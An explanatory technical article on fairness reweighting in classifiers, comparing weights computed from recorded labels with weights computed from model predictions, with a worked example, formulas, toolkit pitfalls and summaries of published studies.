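# Fairness weights from predicted or recorded labels: what each choice corrects

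## What group reweighting is and where labels enter it

Group reweighting is a family of methods for training a classifier to treat groups of people more equally. The practitioner keeps every training example and changes only its weight, so that some combinations of group and outcome count more than others. The best-known version is reweighing, from Kamiran and Calders (2011), *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, describe it as widely used and known for its simplicity.

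Group reweighting sets weights based on how often each outcome occurs in each group. These counts can come from the outcomes recorded in the dataset or from a model's predictions. A model may predict more or fewer positives in a group than the dataset contains, so the two sets of counts usually differ, and so do the resulting weights.

### Labels, losses and weights

A binary classifier is a rule that takes a person's features, such as income or past test results, and returns one of two classes, positive or negative. The positive class is often the outcome people want, such as a loan, an interview or a referral to a specialist. A protected group is a set of people who share an attribute, such as sex, race or age, that the law or the practitioner does not allow as a basis for unequal treatment.

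The recorded label, Y, is the outcome written in the dataset for each person. We assume for now that these labels are correct. Once a model exists, each person also has a predicted label, Ŷ, which is the class the model assigns.

Training works by penalty. A loss function compares the model's output for each example with the label the model should reproduce, and the training procedure looks for the parameters that make the average loss small. Reweighting puts a multiplier in front of each example's loss. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing*, write the weighted objective as

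(1/m) Σ wᵢ · L(yᵢ, h(xᵢ, aᵢ)),

where m is the number of examples, h is the classifier, and example i has features xᵢ, group aᵢ, label yᵢ and weight wᵢ. An example with weight 2 adds as much to the sum as two identical copies would. With weight 0.5 it adds half as much as before.

A weight scales the loss for getting an example wrong and leaves its target label unchanged. Raising the weight on group B's positives increases the loss from missing them, so the fitted model becomes more likely to predict positive for people who resemble them. The effect is small where the features already make the answer clear, but it can change the prediction where they leave doubt.

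Some learners have no explicit loss for the weights to multiply. Kamiran and Calders point out that any method based on frequency counts can add up weights instead of counting examples. For learners that don't accept weights, they resample the data, duplicating examples from cells that need more weight and dropping examples from those that need less.

### An example, and three ways to call it unfair

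Suppose groups A and B have 500 people each. The dataset records 250 positives in A and 150 in B. A model trained on labels like these finds 220 of A's positives and wrongly flags 40 other members of A. It finds 90 of B's positives and wrongly flags 10 other members of B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded positives | 250 | 150 |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Actual positives predicted positive | 220 | 90 |
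| True positive rate | 88% | 60% |
| Actual negatives predicted positive | 40 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 2.9% |
| All predicted positives | 260 | 100 |
| Predicted positive rate | 52% | 20% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose recorded label is positive. The true positive rate is the share of a group's actual positives that the model predicts positive, and the false positive rate is the share of its actual negatives that the model predicts positive.

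The model is right about 430 people in each group, or 86%, so overall accuracy does not show that its mistakes run in opposite directions. Most of its errors in group A are people wrongly flagged, while most in group B are people wrongly passed over.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive prediction across groups. The model predicts positive for 52% of one group and 20% of the other, a gap of 32 percentage points. The gap in the recorded labels it learned from is only 20 points, so the model has widened it, which is known as bias amplification.

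*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity and equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who deserve the positive outcome have the same chance of getting it in every group. The model's true positive rates differ by 28 points. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which differ by about 13 points. Hu and colleagues score equalized odds by the larger of the two gaps, which here would again be 28 points.

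These criteria can conflict even for a perfect model. A classifier that reproduced every recorded label would predict 50% positive in A and 30% in B, so it would satisfy equalized odds exactly but miss demographic parity by 20 points. A main objection Hardt and colleagues raise to demographic parity is that it rules out the perfect predictor when base rates differ. If the model had to predict 40% positive in both groups, or 200 people each, it would have to miss at least 50 of A's actual positives and flag at least 50 of B's actual negatives, however good its features were. They also object that demographic parity constrains only the acceptance rates. A lender could satisfy it by accepting the same share of each group, even if it chose carefully in one and almost at random in the other.

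Both objections depend on the recorded labels. If the labels come from past hiring decisions that favoured one group, a model that reproduces them perfectly also reproduces the favouritism. Kamiran and Calders had this situation in mind when they set out to remove the dependence between group and class. Ionescu and colleagues give the contrasting example of breast cancer, which really is more common in women than in men, so it would be strange to want equal rates of positive prediction from a screening tool. Whether demographic parity is a sensible target therefore depends a good deal on why the base rates differ. Equal opportunity has the same problem, because its denominator is the number of actual positives, and somebody has to decide who those are.

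There is also a simple identity that connects the rates:

predicted positive rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate).

For B this gives 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.029 × 0.70, or 20%. If the model had the same true and false positive rates in B as in A, it would have predicted about 38% of B's members positive. The gap between 52% and 20% therefore reflects both a real difference in base rates and a difference in how the model errs, and counting predictions doesn't separate the two.

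### The reweighing formula

Kamiran and Calders' method sorts the data into cells, one for each combination of group and class, and gives every example in a cell the same weight:

w(a, y) = P(a) · P(y) / P(a, y).

P(a) is the share of the dataset in group a, and P(y) is the share in class y. The numerator, P(a)P(y), is the share the cell would have if group and class were independent, meaning that knowing a person's group did not help predict their class. The denominator, P(a, y), is the cell's actual share. Cells smaller than they would be under independence get weights above 1, and larger cells get weights below 1. With one two-valued protected attribute and two classes, there are four weights, however large the dataset. The number doubles with each further two-valued attribute, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) notes.

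Multiplying a cell's actual share by its weight cancels P(a, y) and leaves P(a) · P(y), so group and label are independent in the weighted data. The weighted shares of the two classes within a group add up to P(a), so every group keeps its original total weight. The weighted shares of the groups within a class add up to P(y), so the overall share of positives also stays the same. The weights change the split between classes inside each group so that it matches the split in the whole dataset.

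Kamiran and Calders illustrate this with ten job applicants, five men and five women. The employer accepted four of the men and two of the women. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so if sex and acceptance were independent, accepted women would be 30% of the total. They are 20%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Rejected women get 0.67, accepted men 0.75, and the one rejected man gets 2. After weighting, each sex has three accepted and two rejected applicants. The rejected man now carries a fifth of the total weight, because the few members of a small cell have to represent everyone independence would have put there.

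Since P(a, y) equals P(a) times the rate of class y within group a, the weight can also be written as the overall rate of class y divided by group a's rate of it. Group size affects the weight only through the overall rate. The two groups' sizes and rates of positives are enough to compute all four weights, whether the rates describe recorded outcomes or predictions.

The guarantee covers only the weighted training data, so a fitted model may still predict positives at different rates across groups for new people. Kamiran and Calders reason that a classifier trained on discrimination-free data will probably make less discriminatory predictions, and they test this by experiment.

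### Three jobs for a label

A reweighting procedure uses labels for three separate purposes, and different labels can serve them, even though the formula has only one symbol, y, for all of them.

The counting label is the one used to compute P(y) and P(a, y), so it determines the size of the four weights. The assigning label determines which of the four weights each example receives. In the running example, the choice of assigning label matters only for the 140 of 1,000 people whose recorded and predicted labels differ. Sixty of them are members of B with a positive record and a negative prediction. They get the weight for B's positives if weights are assigned by recorded label, and the weight for B's negatives if they are assigned by predicted label. The training target is the label used in the loss, which the model learns to reproduce.

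IBM's fairness toolkit AIF360 already keeps these jobs apart. Its `fit` function counts labels and stores the four weights, and `transform` multiplies each example's existing weight by the stored weight for its group and label. An example notebook, *demo lime.ipynb*, runs the two functions in order and then trains a logistic regression on the dataset's labels with the new weights. The AIF360 documentation describes the input to `fit` as a dataset containing true labels, but the code uses whatever labels it receives. A practitioner can therefore pass recorded labels to one function and predictions to the other, on purpose or by accident, without getting an error or warning.

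Kamiran and Calders use recorded labels for all three jobs. Hu and colleagues compute the same ratio from predicted labels and recompute it as the model changes, which is called adaptive reweighting. Their prose describes subgroups formed from the protected attribute and the classifier's predictions, but their formal definition groups examples by recorded label, and their loss also uses the recorded label. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, similarly adjust the weights using the model's rates of positive prediction but assign them by group and recorded label. They leave the labels themselves unchanged because a court could regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data.

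Predictions can also do the third job, serving as training targets. Predicted labels used this way are called pseudo-labels, and people use them mostly when recorded labels are scarce. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) run a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces on unlabelled images. They keep the confident predictions, sample equal numbers of predicted men and predicted women, and retrain the model on the result. Their method, pseudo-balancing, fits the scheme slightly awkwardly because it discards examples where reweighting would shrink their weights, and because gender is both the group and the class. Still, the prediction does every job a label can do. *Fair-SSL* (2021) combines predicted and recorded labels. It adds predictions made with more than 70% confidence to a small set of carefully labelled examples, then counts subgroups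 by protected attribute and class.

| Counting label | Assigning label | Training target | Typical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | Recorded | Reweighing (Kamiran and Calders) |
| Predicted | Recorded | Recorded | Adaptive priority reweighing (Hu and colleagues) |
| Predicted | Predicted | Recorded | Reweighing in AIF360 with predictions passed to both functions, then training on the original labels |
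| Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Pseudo-balancing (Dong and colleagues) |

### The question

The practitioner with groups A and B wants to retrain the model with weights. The base rates are 50% for A and 30% for B, and the predicted positive rates are 52% and 20%. The weights can be computed from either pair. Would weights computed from the predicted rates correct the disparity or reinforce it?

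One reason to use predicted labels is that the predictions are what people in B face, and the gap between the groups is larger in the predictions than in the records. A correction based on recorded labels might therefore be too weak for this model. One reason to use recorded labels is that B's predicted positive rate of 20% is low partly because the model missed 60 people whose recorded label is positive. A procedure that uses only predicted labels cannot identify those 60 people.

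## Weights counted on recorded labels

In the running example, the reweighing weights depend only on the group sizes and the recorded positives. Each group has half of the 1,000 people, and 40% of all recorded labels are positive. If group and label were independent, each group's positives would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the dataset and its negatives 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Dividing these expected shares by the actual shares gives the four weights.

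| Cell | People | Actual share | Share under independence | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 250 | 25% | 20% | 0.80 | 200 |
| A, negative | 250 | 25% | 30% | 1.20 | 300 |
| B, positive | 150 | 15% | 20% | 1.33 | 200 |
| B, negative | 350 | 35% | 30% | 0.86 | 300 |

Each group now has 200 weighted positives out of 500, so A's rate falls from 50% to 40% and B's rises from 30% to 40%. The weights don't depend on the model's predictions, and would be the same whether the model found every positive in B or none.

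### The effect on a logistic regression

A logistic regression scores each person in log-odds, logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of a positive label. The score is a constant plus a contribution from each feature, and we assume here that group is one of the features.

Take the people in group g who share the same features x. Their odds of a positive label are P(Y=1 | x, g) / P(Y=0 | x, g). Weighting multiplies the positives among them by w(g, 1) and the negatives by w(g, 0), so it multiplies their odds by w(g, 1) / w(g, 0). Each weight equals the overall rate of a class divided by the group's rate of it, so this ratio is the overall odds of a positive label divided by the odds within the group. In log-odds, everyone in group g therefore moves by

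logit P(Y=1) − logit P(Y=1 | g).

The shift is −0.41 − (−0.85) = +0.44 for B and −0.41 − 0 = −0.41 for A. Within each group, it is the same whatever a person's other features are, so the model can account for it by changing its constant and its group coefficient, and the other coefficients don't change. Ionescu and colleagues, who give this identity, add that it holds in large samples, for a regression without a penalty on large coefficients, and only if the true log-odds are a sum of the kind the model assumes.

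A member of B with a 45% chance of a positive label gets a score of 56% from the reweighted model. A member of A with a 55% chance gets 45%. At the usual cut-off of 50%, the model accepts the first person and rejects the second. The original model would give the same decisions with cut-offs of 60% for A and 39% for B. For this kind of model, reweighing amounts to using a separate cut-off for each group, although nobody chooses the cut-offs explicitly.

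### Why the predictions can still differ

Equal rates of positive labels in the weighted data do not guarantee equal rates of positive predictions. The simplest reason is that the model is then applied to people who are not weighted. Suppose the reweighted model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. In the weighted data, it predicts positive for 38% of each group. In the unweighted population, where the base rates are still 50% and 30%, it predicts positive for 45% of A and 31% of B. The better the features predict the label, the closer this gap gets to the original 20 points, which it reaches if the model is perfect.

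Features can also carry information about group that the label does not account for. Every member of a cell gets the same weight, so the weights change how much the cell counts but not its members' features. If B's actual positives have lower test scores than A's, a model that relies on test scores will still rank them lower.

Removing group from the inputs does not solve this, because other features can stand in for it. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect and measured it by training decision trees on unweighted data with and without the protected attribute. On US census data, the gap in positive predictions between men and women was 16.48 percentage points with sex as an input and 16.65 without it. On a dataset of US communities and their crime rates, the gap between communities with larger and smaller Black populations fell from 40.14 to 38.07 points. Removal helped much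 only on the Dutch census, where the gap between men and women fell from 34.91 to 17.92 points.

When a model accepts people who score above 50%, two groups with the same average score can have very different acceptance rates. If everyone in one group scores 40%, the model accepts none of them. If half of the other group scores 70% and half scores 10%, the average is still 40%, but the model accepts half of them.

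The effect of the weights also depends on the type of model. A model that can use only one feature, such as income, may be unable to raise B's scores while lowering A's. A model can also be so flexible that the weights have no effect. For example, a decision tree that grows until every training example has its own leaf reproduces all the recorded labels, whatever the weights are.

*Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* (Hastings Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2023) compared five types of model on the census data and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. On the census data, reweighing cut logistic regression's gap between the sexes from 36 points to 7. The figures for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar examples, barely changed, as one would expect if the weights were never passed to it.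 On COMPAS, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, had a 15-point gap against one racial group before reweighing and a 15-point gap against the other after it.

Their decision tree shows the flexible case, probably by accident. After reweighing, it scored a perfect 1.0 on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives. Nobody predicts income from census data that well, so the tree was most likely scored on training examples it had memorised, and the other figures also warrant some caution. Because the tree made no errors, its error rates were equal across groups, but the share of men it predicted to have high income was still 19 percentage points higher than the share of women.

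### What Kamiran and Calders tested

Kamiran and Calders measured discrimination as the demographic parity gap. They wanted the most accurate classifier that brings this gap to zero, and they stated three assumptions.

They judge accuracy against the recorded labels, though they concede that this is debatable if a biased process produced those labels. They want a classifier that does not use the protected attribute when it makes predictions, because using it could introduce reverse discrimination for which someone might be legally liable. They also want the overall share of positive predictions to stay close to the share of positive labels in the data, since banks can make only a limited number of loans and universities have a limited number of places.

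The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the log-odds calculation. If the model cannot see group, it cannot simply shift each group's scores up or down, so any correction it makes has to come through proxies for group.

Kamiran and Calders also worked out the least accuracy that a fair classifier must give up. Starting from a perfect classifier and keeping the overall share of positives fixed, accuracy falls by

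2 × (share of people in A) × (share in B) × (reduction in the gap).

In the running example, the loss is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 points, or 10 points of accuracy. This corresponds to the 100 wrong decisions a perfect model would have to make to satisfy demographic parity. A real model can at first lose less accuracy for each point by which the gap between groups shrinks, because the first predictions to change are the least certain ones, and some of those were already wrong.

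The experiment they describe in most detail used the Census Income dataset, which records whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year. The recorded rate of high income is 19.45 percentage points higher for men than for women. They split the data into ten parts, tested on each in turn after training on the other nine, and reweighed only the training parts. Reweighing reduced the gap compared with untreated models and kept accuracy high, but they present its results in plots, without a table of figures.

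Two of their other methods, massaging and preferential sampling, did better than reweighing on the trade-off between accuracy and the gap. Massaging changes the recorded labels of borderline cases, and preferential sampling duplicates or drops the examples nearest the decision boundary. With a decision tree, preferential sampling cut the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Like reweighing, it takes its cell sizes from recorded labels, but it uses a model's scores to choose which members of a cell to copy or remove. It may do better because this concentrates the changes where predictions are most likely to flip.

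### Which group bears the cost

Ionescu and colleagues simulated data with accurate labels. In real data the labels may be wrong, so when reweighing shrinks a gap, it can be hard to tell whether the model has become better for one group or worse for the other. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 people, with 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Each person's label was generated from group membership and three features that were unrelated to group. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the people, and its prevalence was about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, compared with 10% in group B. They repeated the whole simulation, with its six conditions, 3,000 times.

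With logistic regression, reweighing roughly halved the gap in positive predictions, from 3.8 to 1.7 points when A had the lower prevalence and from 4.1 to 2.1 when A had the higher. The gap in false negative rates (the share of actual positives the model misses) shrank more, from 15.8 to 2.6 points in the first case and from 10.3 to 2.1 in the second. When prevalence was equal, reweighing changed almost nothing.

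The log-odds identity explains why the prediction gap only halved. In the simulation, being in the higher-prevalence group A adds 0.7 to a person's log-odds with the other features held fixed. Reweighing removes only the difference between the groups' overall log-odds, which is about 0.34 for rates of 13.5% and 10%. About half of the group coefficient therefore remains, and because the features were unrelated to group, about half of the prediction gap remains too.

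The narrower gap in false negative rates looks less attractive when it comes mostly from one group doing worse. When the higher-prevalence group was a minority, its false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which accounted for 74% of the narrowing. The other group's improvement accounted for only 26%.

| Size of the higher-prevalence group | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its false negative rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to that rise |
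|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | −0.26 | 6.1 | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | −0.16 to −0.18 | 3.6 to 5.3 | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | −0.07 | 2.0 | 20 | 15% |

Reweighing moves both groups' rates towards the overall rate. The overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group's rate moves further.

By these figures, a population of 10,000 with a 20% minority would have about 16 more missed cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority. A practitioner who looked only at totals would not see this shift. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition.

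Ionescu and colleagues describe reweighing as a demographic-parity intervention, though people often use it to reduce differences in error rates. In their simulation, it came closer to equalized odds. After reweighing, the true positive rates were about 63% for the minority and 61% for the majority, and the false positive rates, inferred from the figures, were about 3% in both. With base rates of 13.5% and 10%, these error rates would produce a gap of about 2 percentage points in positive predictions, which matches the gap that remained. This result might satisfy someone who wants equal error rates, but it would not satisfy someone running a screening programme who wanted to find more cases in one group without losing any in the other.

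The result does not depend on logistic regression. The false negative rate of a higher-prevalence minority rose by between 3.9 and 6.2 points under all six classifiers. The other five were a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting (which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and a small neural network. With the decision tree, the groups' false negative rates in that condition were only 0.3 points apart before reweighing and 4.3 points apart afterward. This can happen because the weights depend on differences in recorded labels, whether or not the model's error rates differ between groups.

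These simulations favour a clean result because group was an input to every model and no other feature was related to it. They also treat the labels as accurate. If one group's cases often go unrecorded, the same shift may correct an error instead of causing one.

### Other weights for the same cells

Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, also count recorded labels, but they aim at equalized odds. Their weight is the number of people in a group divided by the number in the cell:

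w(a, y) = |A = a| / |A = a, Y = y|.

In the running example, this gives weights of 2 for both of A's cells, 3.33 for B's positives and 1.43 for B's negatives. Each group then has equal weighted numbers of positives and negatives, whereas reweighing would give each group the overall split of 40 to 60. The logistic regression described earlier then accepts anyone whose original probability is above their own group's base rate, which is 50% for A and 30% for B.

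The argument for an even split starts from how logistic regression fits its group coefficients. If each group has its own constant, the weighted errors within each group sum to zero. Write c₁ for a group's average score among actual positives, c₀ for its average score among actual negatives, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of each. Then

w₁n₁(1 − c₁) = w₀n₀c₀.

Equalized odds, applied to average scores, requires the same c₁ and the same c₀ in every group. That is possible only if the weighted ratio of positives to negatives, w₁n₁ / w₀n₀, is the same in every group. Reweighing and FairBalance both meet this condition. FairBalance sets the ratio to 1, which forces c₁ + c₀ = 1 in each group. The average odds difference, the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates, is therefore zero when computed on scores in the training data.

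That guarantee is limited because the two gaps can cancel. One group could have average scores of 0.8 for positives and 0.2 for negatives, and another 0.6 and 0.4. Both pairs sum to 1, yet the model gives the second group's positives much lower scores. The guarantee also covers only average scores, while people receive decisions that depend on whether their scores pass a cut-off.

Yu and colleagues tested logistic regression on eight datasets, with 30 random splits of each. On the score-based average odds difference, FairBalance was in the top rank on all eight datasets and reweighing on six. On the score-based gap in true positive rates, reweighing was in the top rank on six and FairBalance on four. For three of the datasets, the next table shows the gaps between the two groups furthest apart, calculated from actual decisions instead of scores.

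| Dataset | Weights | Accuracy | Gap in true positive rates | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income | None | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| | Reweighing | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| | FairBalance | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| COMPAS | None | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| | Reweighing | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | FairBalance | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Credit card default | None | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
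| | Reweighing | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | FairBalance | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

FairBalance does well on the first two datasets. On credit card default, it lowers accuracy by 12 points and widens both gaps in decisions, even though both score-based gaps shrink to 0.02 or less. A practitioner who cares about decisions should measure the gaps in decisions directly.

Both formulas fix the weights in advance. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* compares reweighing with a search for better values. The search starts with 20 random sets of weights, each with one weight between 0 and 2 per cell. It trains a random forest with each set and scores the forest on prediction and fairness. It then combines and alters the better sets over 50 generations. The paper compares the methods on eleven datasets by the range and quality of the trade-offs their models offer between prediction and fairness.

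Evolved weights beat both reweighing and equal weights on ten datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only two when a measure of false negatives replaced demographic parity. Across all datasets, reweighing's trade-offs between accuracy and fairness did not differ significantly from those of equal weights under either fairness goal.

The comparison favours the search to some extent. Evolution produces up to 1,000 different sets of weights, while reweighing has one set and varies only the forest's random seed, so evolved weights naturally cover more trade-offs. Demographic parity can also improve without helping anyone. In a six-person example from the same paper, one group's acceptance rate falls from 75% to 25% while the other's stays at zero, which shrinks the gap by 50 points without changing accuracy. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the formula's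 weights are the best for any particular model.

### When a library receives predictions by mistake

All of these results assume that the counts come from recorded labels. AIF360 users can easily break that assumption without noticing, because the toolkit stores predictions in the same kind of object as the original data. For example, another of its notebooks, *demo lfr.ipynb*, copies the test dataset and overwrites the copy's `labels` field with 1 or 0, depending on whether each score passes a cut-off. The copy keeps the original's features, groups and format.

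Given a copy like this for the running example, the reweighing routine would return a weight of 1.80 for B's positives, compared with 1.33 from the recorded labels.

AIF360 calculates new weights by adding up the weights already in the dataset instead of counting people. A second pass over recorded labels therefore changes nothing, because group and label are already independent in the weighted data and all four new weights equal 1. If the second pass uses predictions instead, AIF360 counts them using the first round's weights, and the new weights need not equal 1. It then multiplies them into the old weights.

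AIF360's version of the routine in the style of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, takes the labels as a single array, `y`. This array is described as training labels and is used both to compute the weights and to assign them. According to its *Preprocessing* page, scikit-fair makes the same call for reweighing and for FairBalance. It also offers a wrapper that computes the weights and trains the classifier in one step. Predictions passed to the wrapper would also become the training target, so the new model would learn to copy the model that made them.

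To catch the mistake, one can add up the final weights by group and recorded label, then compare the weighted share of positives in each group. If the weights came from recorded labels, the shares will match, at 40% in both groups of the running example.

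## Weights counted on predictions

Some methods deliberately count predicted labels when setting weights. In the running example, this gives B's positives a weight of 1.80. Whether that is better than 1.33 depends on why the model's predictions differ from the records.

### From recorded rates to predicted rates

The identity that connects predicted rates to base rates comes from counting people. In a group of n people with base rate b, the model predicts positive for TPR × nb recorded positives and FPR × n(1 − b) recorded negatives, where TPR and FPR are the group's true and false positive rates. Dividing the total by n gives

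predicted rate = TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b).

For A, this is 0.88 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.50, or 52%. Each group needs its own error rates.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, subtract the recorded rate from the predicted rate. The difference is the share of the group that the model wrongly flags minus the share it misses. In group A this is 8% − 6%, so the predicted rate is 2 points above the recorded rate. In group B it is 2% − 12%, so the predicted rate is 10 points below. The gap between the groups therefore grows by 12 points, from 20 in the records to 32 in the predictions. Half of this growth comes from A's larger share of wrongly flagged people and half from B's larger share of missed people.

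If the error rates were the same in both groups, the gap would shrink. The identity would then give

predicted gap = (TPR − FPR) × recorded gap,

and TPR − FPR is below 1 for any imperfect model. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the same result for two samples sorted by one imperfect classifier. With A's error rates in both groups, the predicted gap would be 0.72 × 20, or 14.4 points. The other 17.6 of the 32 points come from the model's different error rates in B. (Starting from B's error rates instead, the split is 11.4 and 20.6.) A model that widens the gap in its labels must therefore have different error rates in the two groups. The converse doesn't hold, because unequal errors can offset each other.

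### What the extra correction depends on

The model predicts a positive label for 36% of the 1,000 people. If predictions were independent of group, each group would have 180 predicted positives and 320 predicted negatives. Dividing these numbers by each group's actual counts of predicted positives and negatives gives the weights.

| Cell | Predicted count | Weight from predictions | Weight from recorded labels |
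|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 260 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A, negative | 240 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| B, positive | 100 | 1.80 | 1.33 |
| B, negative | 400 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

All four weights are further from 1 than the recorded-label weights. In B, a positive counts 2.25 times as much as a negative, compared with 1.56 times under the recorded-label weights. In A, it counts 0.52 times as much, compared with 0.67.

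These ratios come from the odds of a positive in each group. A's odds are 2.33 times B's in the records and 4.33 times B's in the predictions. Each set of weights is sized to cancel the difference in the labels it came from. The weights from predictions therefore correct by a further factor of 1.86, which is due entirely to the model's errors.

However, the counts reflect only the net effect of those errors. Suppose the model still missed 60 of B's positives but also wrongly flagged 60 of B's negatives, and made 30 errors of each kind in A. It would predict 250 positives in A and 150 in B, as many as the records contain, so both methods would give the same weights even though the true positive rates would still be 88% in A and 60% in B.

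Prediction-based weights can also be weaker than recorded-label weights. If the model had group A's error rates in both groups, it would predict positive for 52% of A and 38% of B, and B's positives would get a weight of only 1.19. If it predicted positive equally often in both groups, all four weights would be 1, however unequal the records were. This makes sense if the aim is demographic parity in the model's decisions, since no gap remains to correct, but less sense if the aim is to correct differences in error rates.

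### Cut-offs and nearly empty cells

Counting decisions and adding up probabilities can give very different weights, because a cut-off can separate groups with similar scores. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male applicants. If sex is the only feature, the best model gives every woman a score of 49% and every man 51%. With a cut-off of 50%, the company hires all the men and none of the women, so a 2-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. Adding up the scores gives weights close to 1. Counting the decisions gives no predicted positives among the women, so the formula divides by zero.

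Plecko and Bareinboim also point out that a cut-off can shrink a gap between groups. For example, if one group's scores were all 60% and the other's all 90%, a model with a cut-off below 60% would accept everyone.

Weights based on summed probabilities often match the recorded-label weights. Scores are calibrated if about 30% of the people with a score of 30% are actual positives, and likewise for every other score. If B's scores are calibrated, they average 90% among the 100 people predicted positive and 15% among the 400 predicted negative. They therefore sum to 90 + 60 = 150, the number of recorded positives. Within each group, the sum also equals the number of recorded positives in the training data for any unweighted, unpenalised logistic regression with a constant for each group, because its errors within each group sum to zero. The cut-off could therefore account for all of the widening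 from 20 to 32 points.

*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in US voter files. Campaigns and researchers often use these files to guess voters' race from details such as name and address, so the predicted label here is race itself. The study compared these guesses with the race that 6.4 million North Carolina voters had reported. Assigning each voter the most likely race put the African-American share of voters 28.2% below the self-reported share. Poorly calibrated scores accounted for 16.3 points of the shortfall, and picking the most likely race accounted for the other 11.9. Keeping only confident guesses made the undercount worse, so other methods that count only confident predictions may have the same problem.

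Dong, Schein and colleagues also prove that calibration alone does not remove the problem unless the model can identify every person's class with certainty. They recommend using the scores directly where possible. For reweighting, though, decisions are the right thing to count if the aim is to equalise acceptance rates, while calibrated probabilities are better for estimating how many positives a group really has.

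Counting weights on predictions is risky when a cell is almost empty. If the model predicted positive for only 2 members of B, the weight for B's positives would be 65.5. One more positive prediction would reduce it to 43.8. If all 150 of B's recorded positives received a weight of 65.5, their total weight would be nearly 13 times that of everyone else.

Hu and colleagues limit this by adding a constant, α, to the top and bottom of the fraction:

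(number predicted y × size of group a + α) / (m × number in group a predicted y + α).

They try values of α from 0 to 10,000. In the running example, a value of 10,000 lowers the weight of 1.80 only to 1.73, but lowers the weight of 65.5 to 11.8. With no predicted positives in B, the weight would be 14. The protection depends on the size of the dataset, because adding α to the denominator is like adding α/m people to the cell. With α at 10,000, that is 10 people in the running example but only a fifth of a person in a dataset the size of Census Income. A practitioner with a large dataset should therefore set the constant as a number of people or limit the weights directly.

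### When models widen a gap

Prediction-based weights correct more strongly than recorded-label weights mainly when the model amplifies bias. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested when models do this. They randomly made half of the object classes in three standard image datasets positive and half negative. They then created two groups by inverting some of the images, so that they looked like photographic negatives. Inversion had nothing to do with the object in the picture, so the researchers could choose how strongly group and class were related. At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. They averaged most results over 20 random assignments of the classes.

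The neural networks did not amplify bias when group and class were unrelated. They consistently amplified it at intermediate levels of bias, and amplification generally grew with the bias in the data until that bias was close to its maximum. Networks with very little capacity amplified bias most, perhaps because they relied on inversion, the easy signal. Amplification fell as capacity grew, then rose again in the largest networks. It was also lower with very small and very large training sets than with medium-sized ones.

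The timing of the effect supports the idea that the networks amplify bias because the group is easy to recognise. Amplification was strongest early in training and declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, making inversion the class and the object the group, the networks dampened the bias early in training. In another test, Hall and colleagues blended an image showing the class with one showing the group. The networks dampened bias when the group image was faint and amplified it when the group image was much more visible than the class image.

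These experiments cover only images and artificial groups. They suggest that amplification is a particular risk when a model receives group membership as an input, or has close proxies for it, and the outcome is hard to predict. They also suggest trying other remedies before reweighting, such as changing the model's size, the penalty on large coefficients, or the length of training. Reducing amplification in these ways can lower accuracy. The penalty that minimised amplification was almost three times the one that gave the best accuracy.

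With real people, the effect can be much smaller than in the running example. Wang and colleagues trained a language model to grade answers to five questions from a California science test. Students still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers and rarely got the top score. The researchers used roughly 1,400 training answers per question and repeated the training ten times. The model widened the gap in top scores between English learners and other students on all five questions, by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points. The increase was 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human grades, compared with 60% in the running example.

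They also tried adding 20 copies of top-scoring answers by English learners, which has much the same effect as giving those answers more weight. The gap widened less on three questions and more on two, and every change was smaller than the variation between training runs. Extra weight may not help much when a model has only a few examples to learn from.

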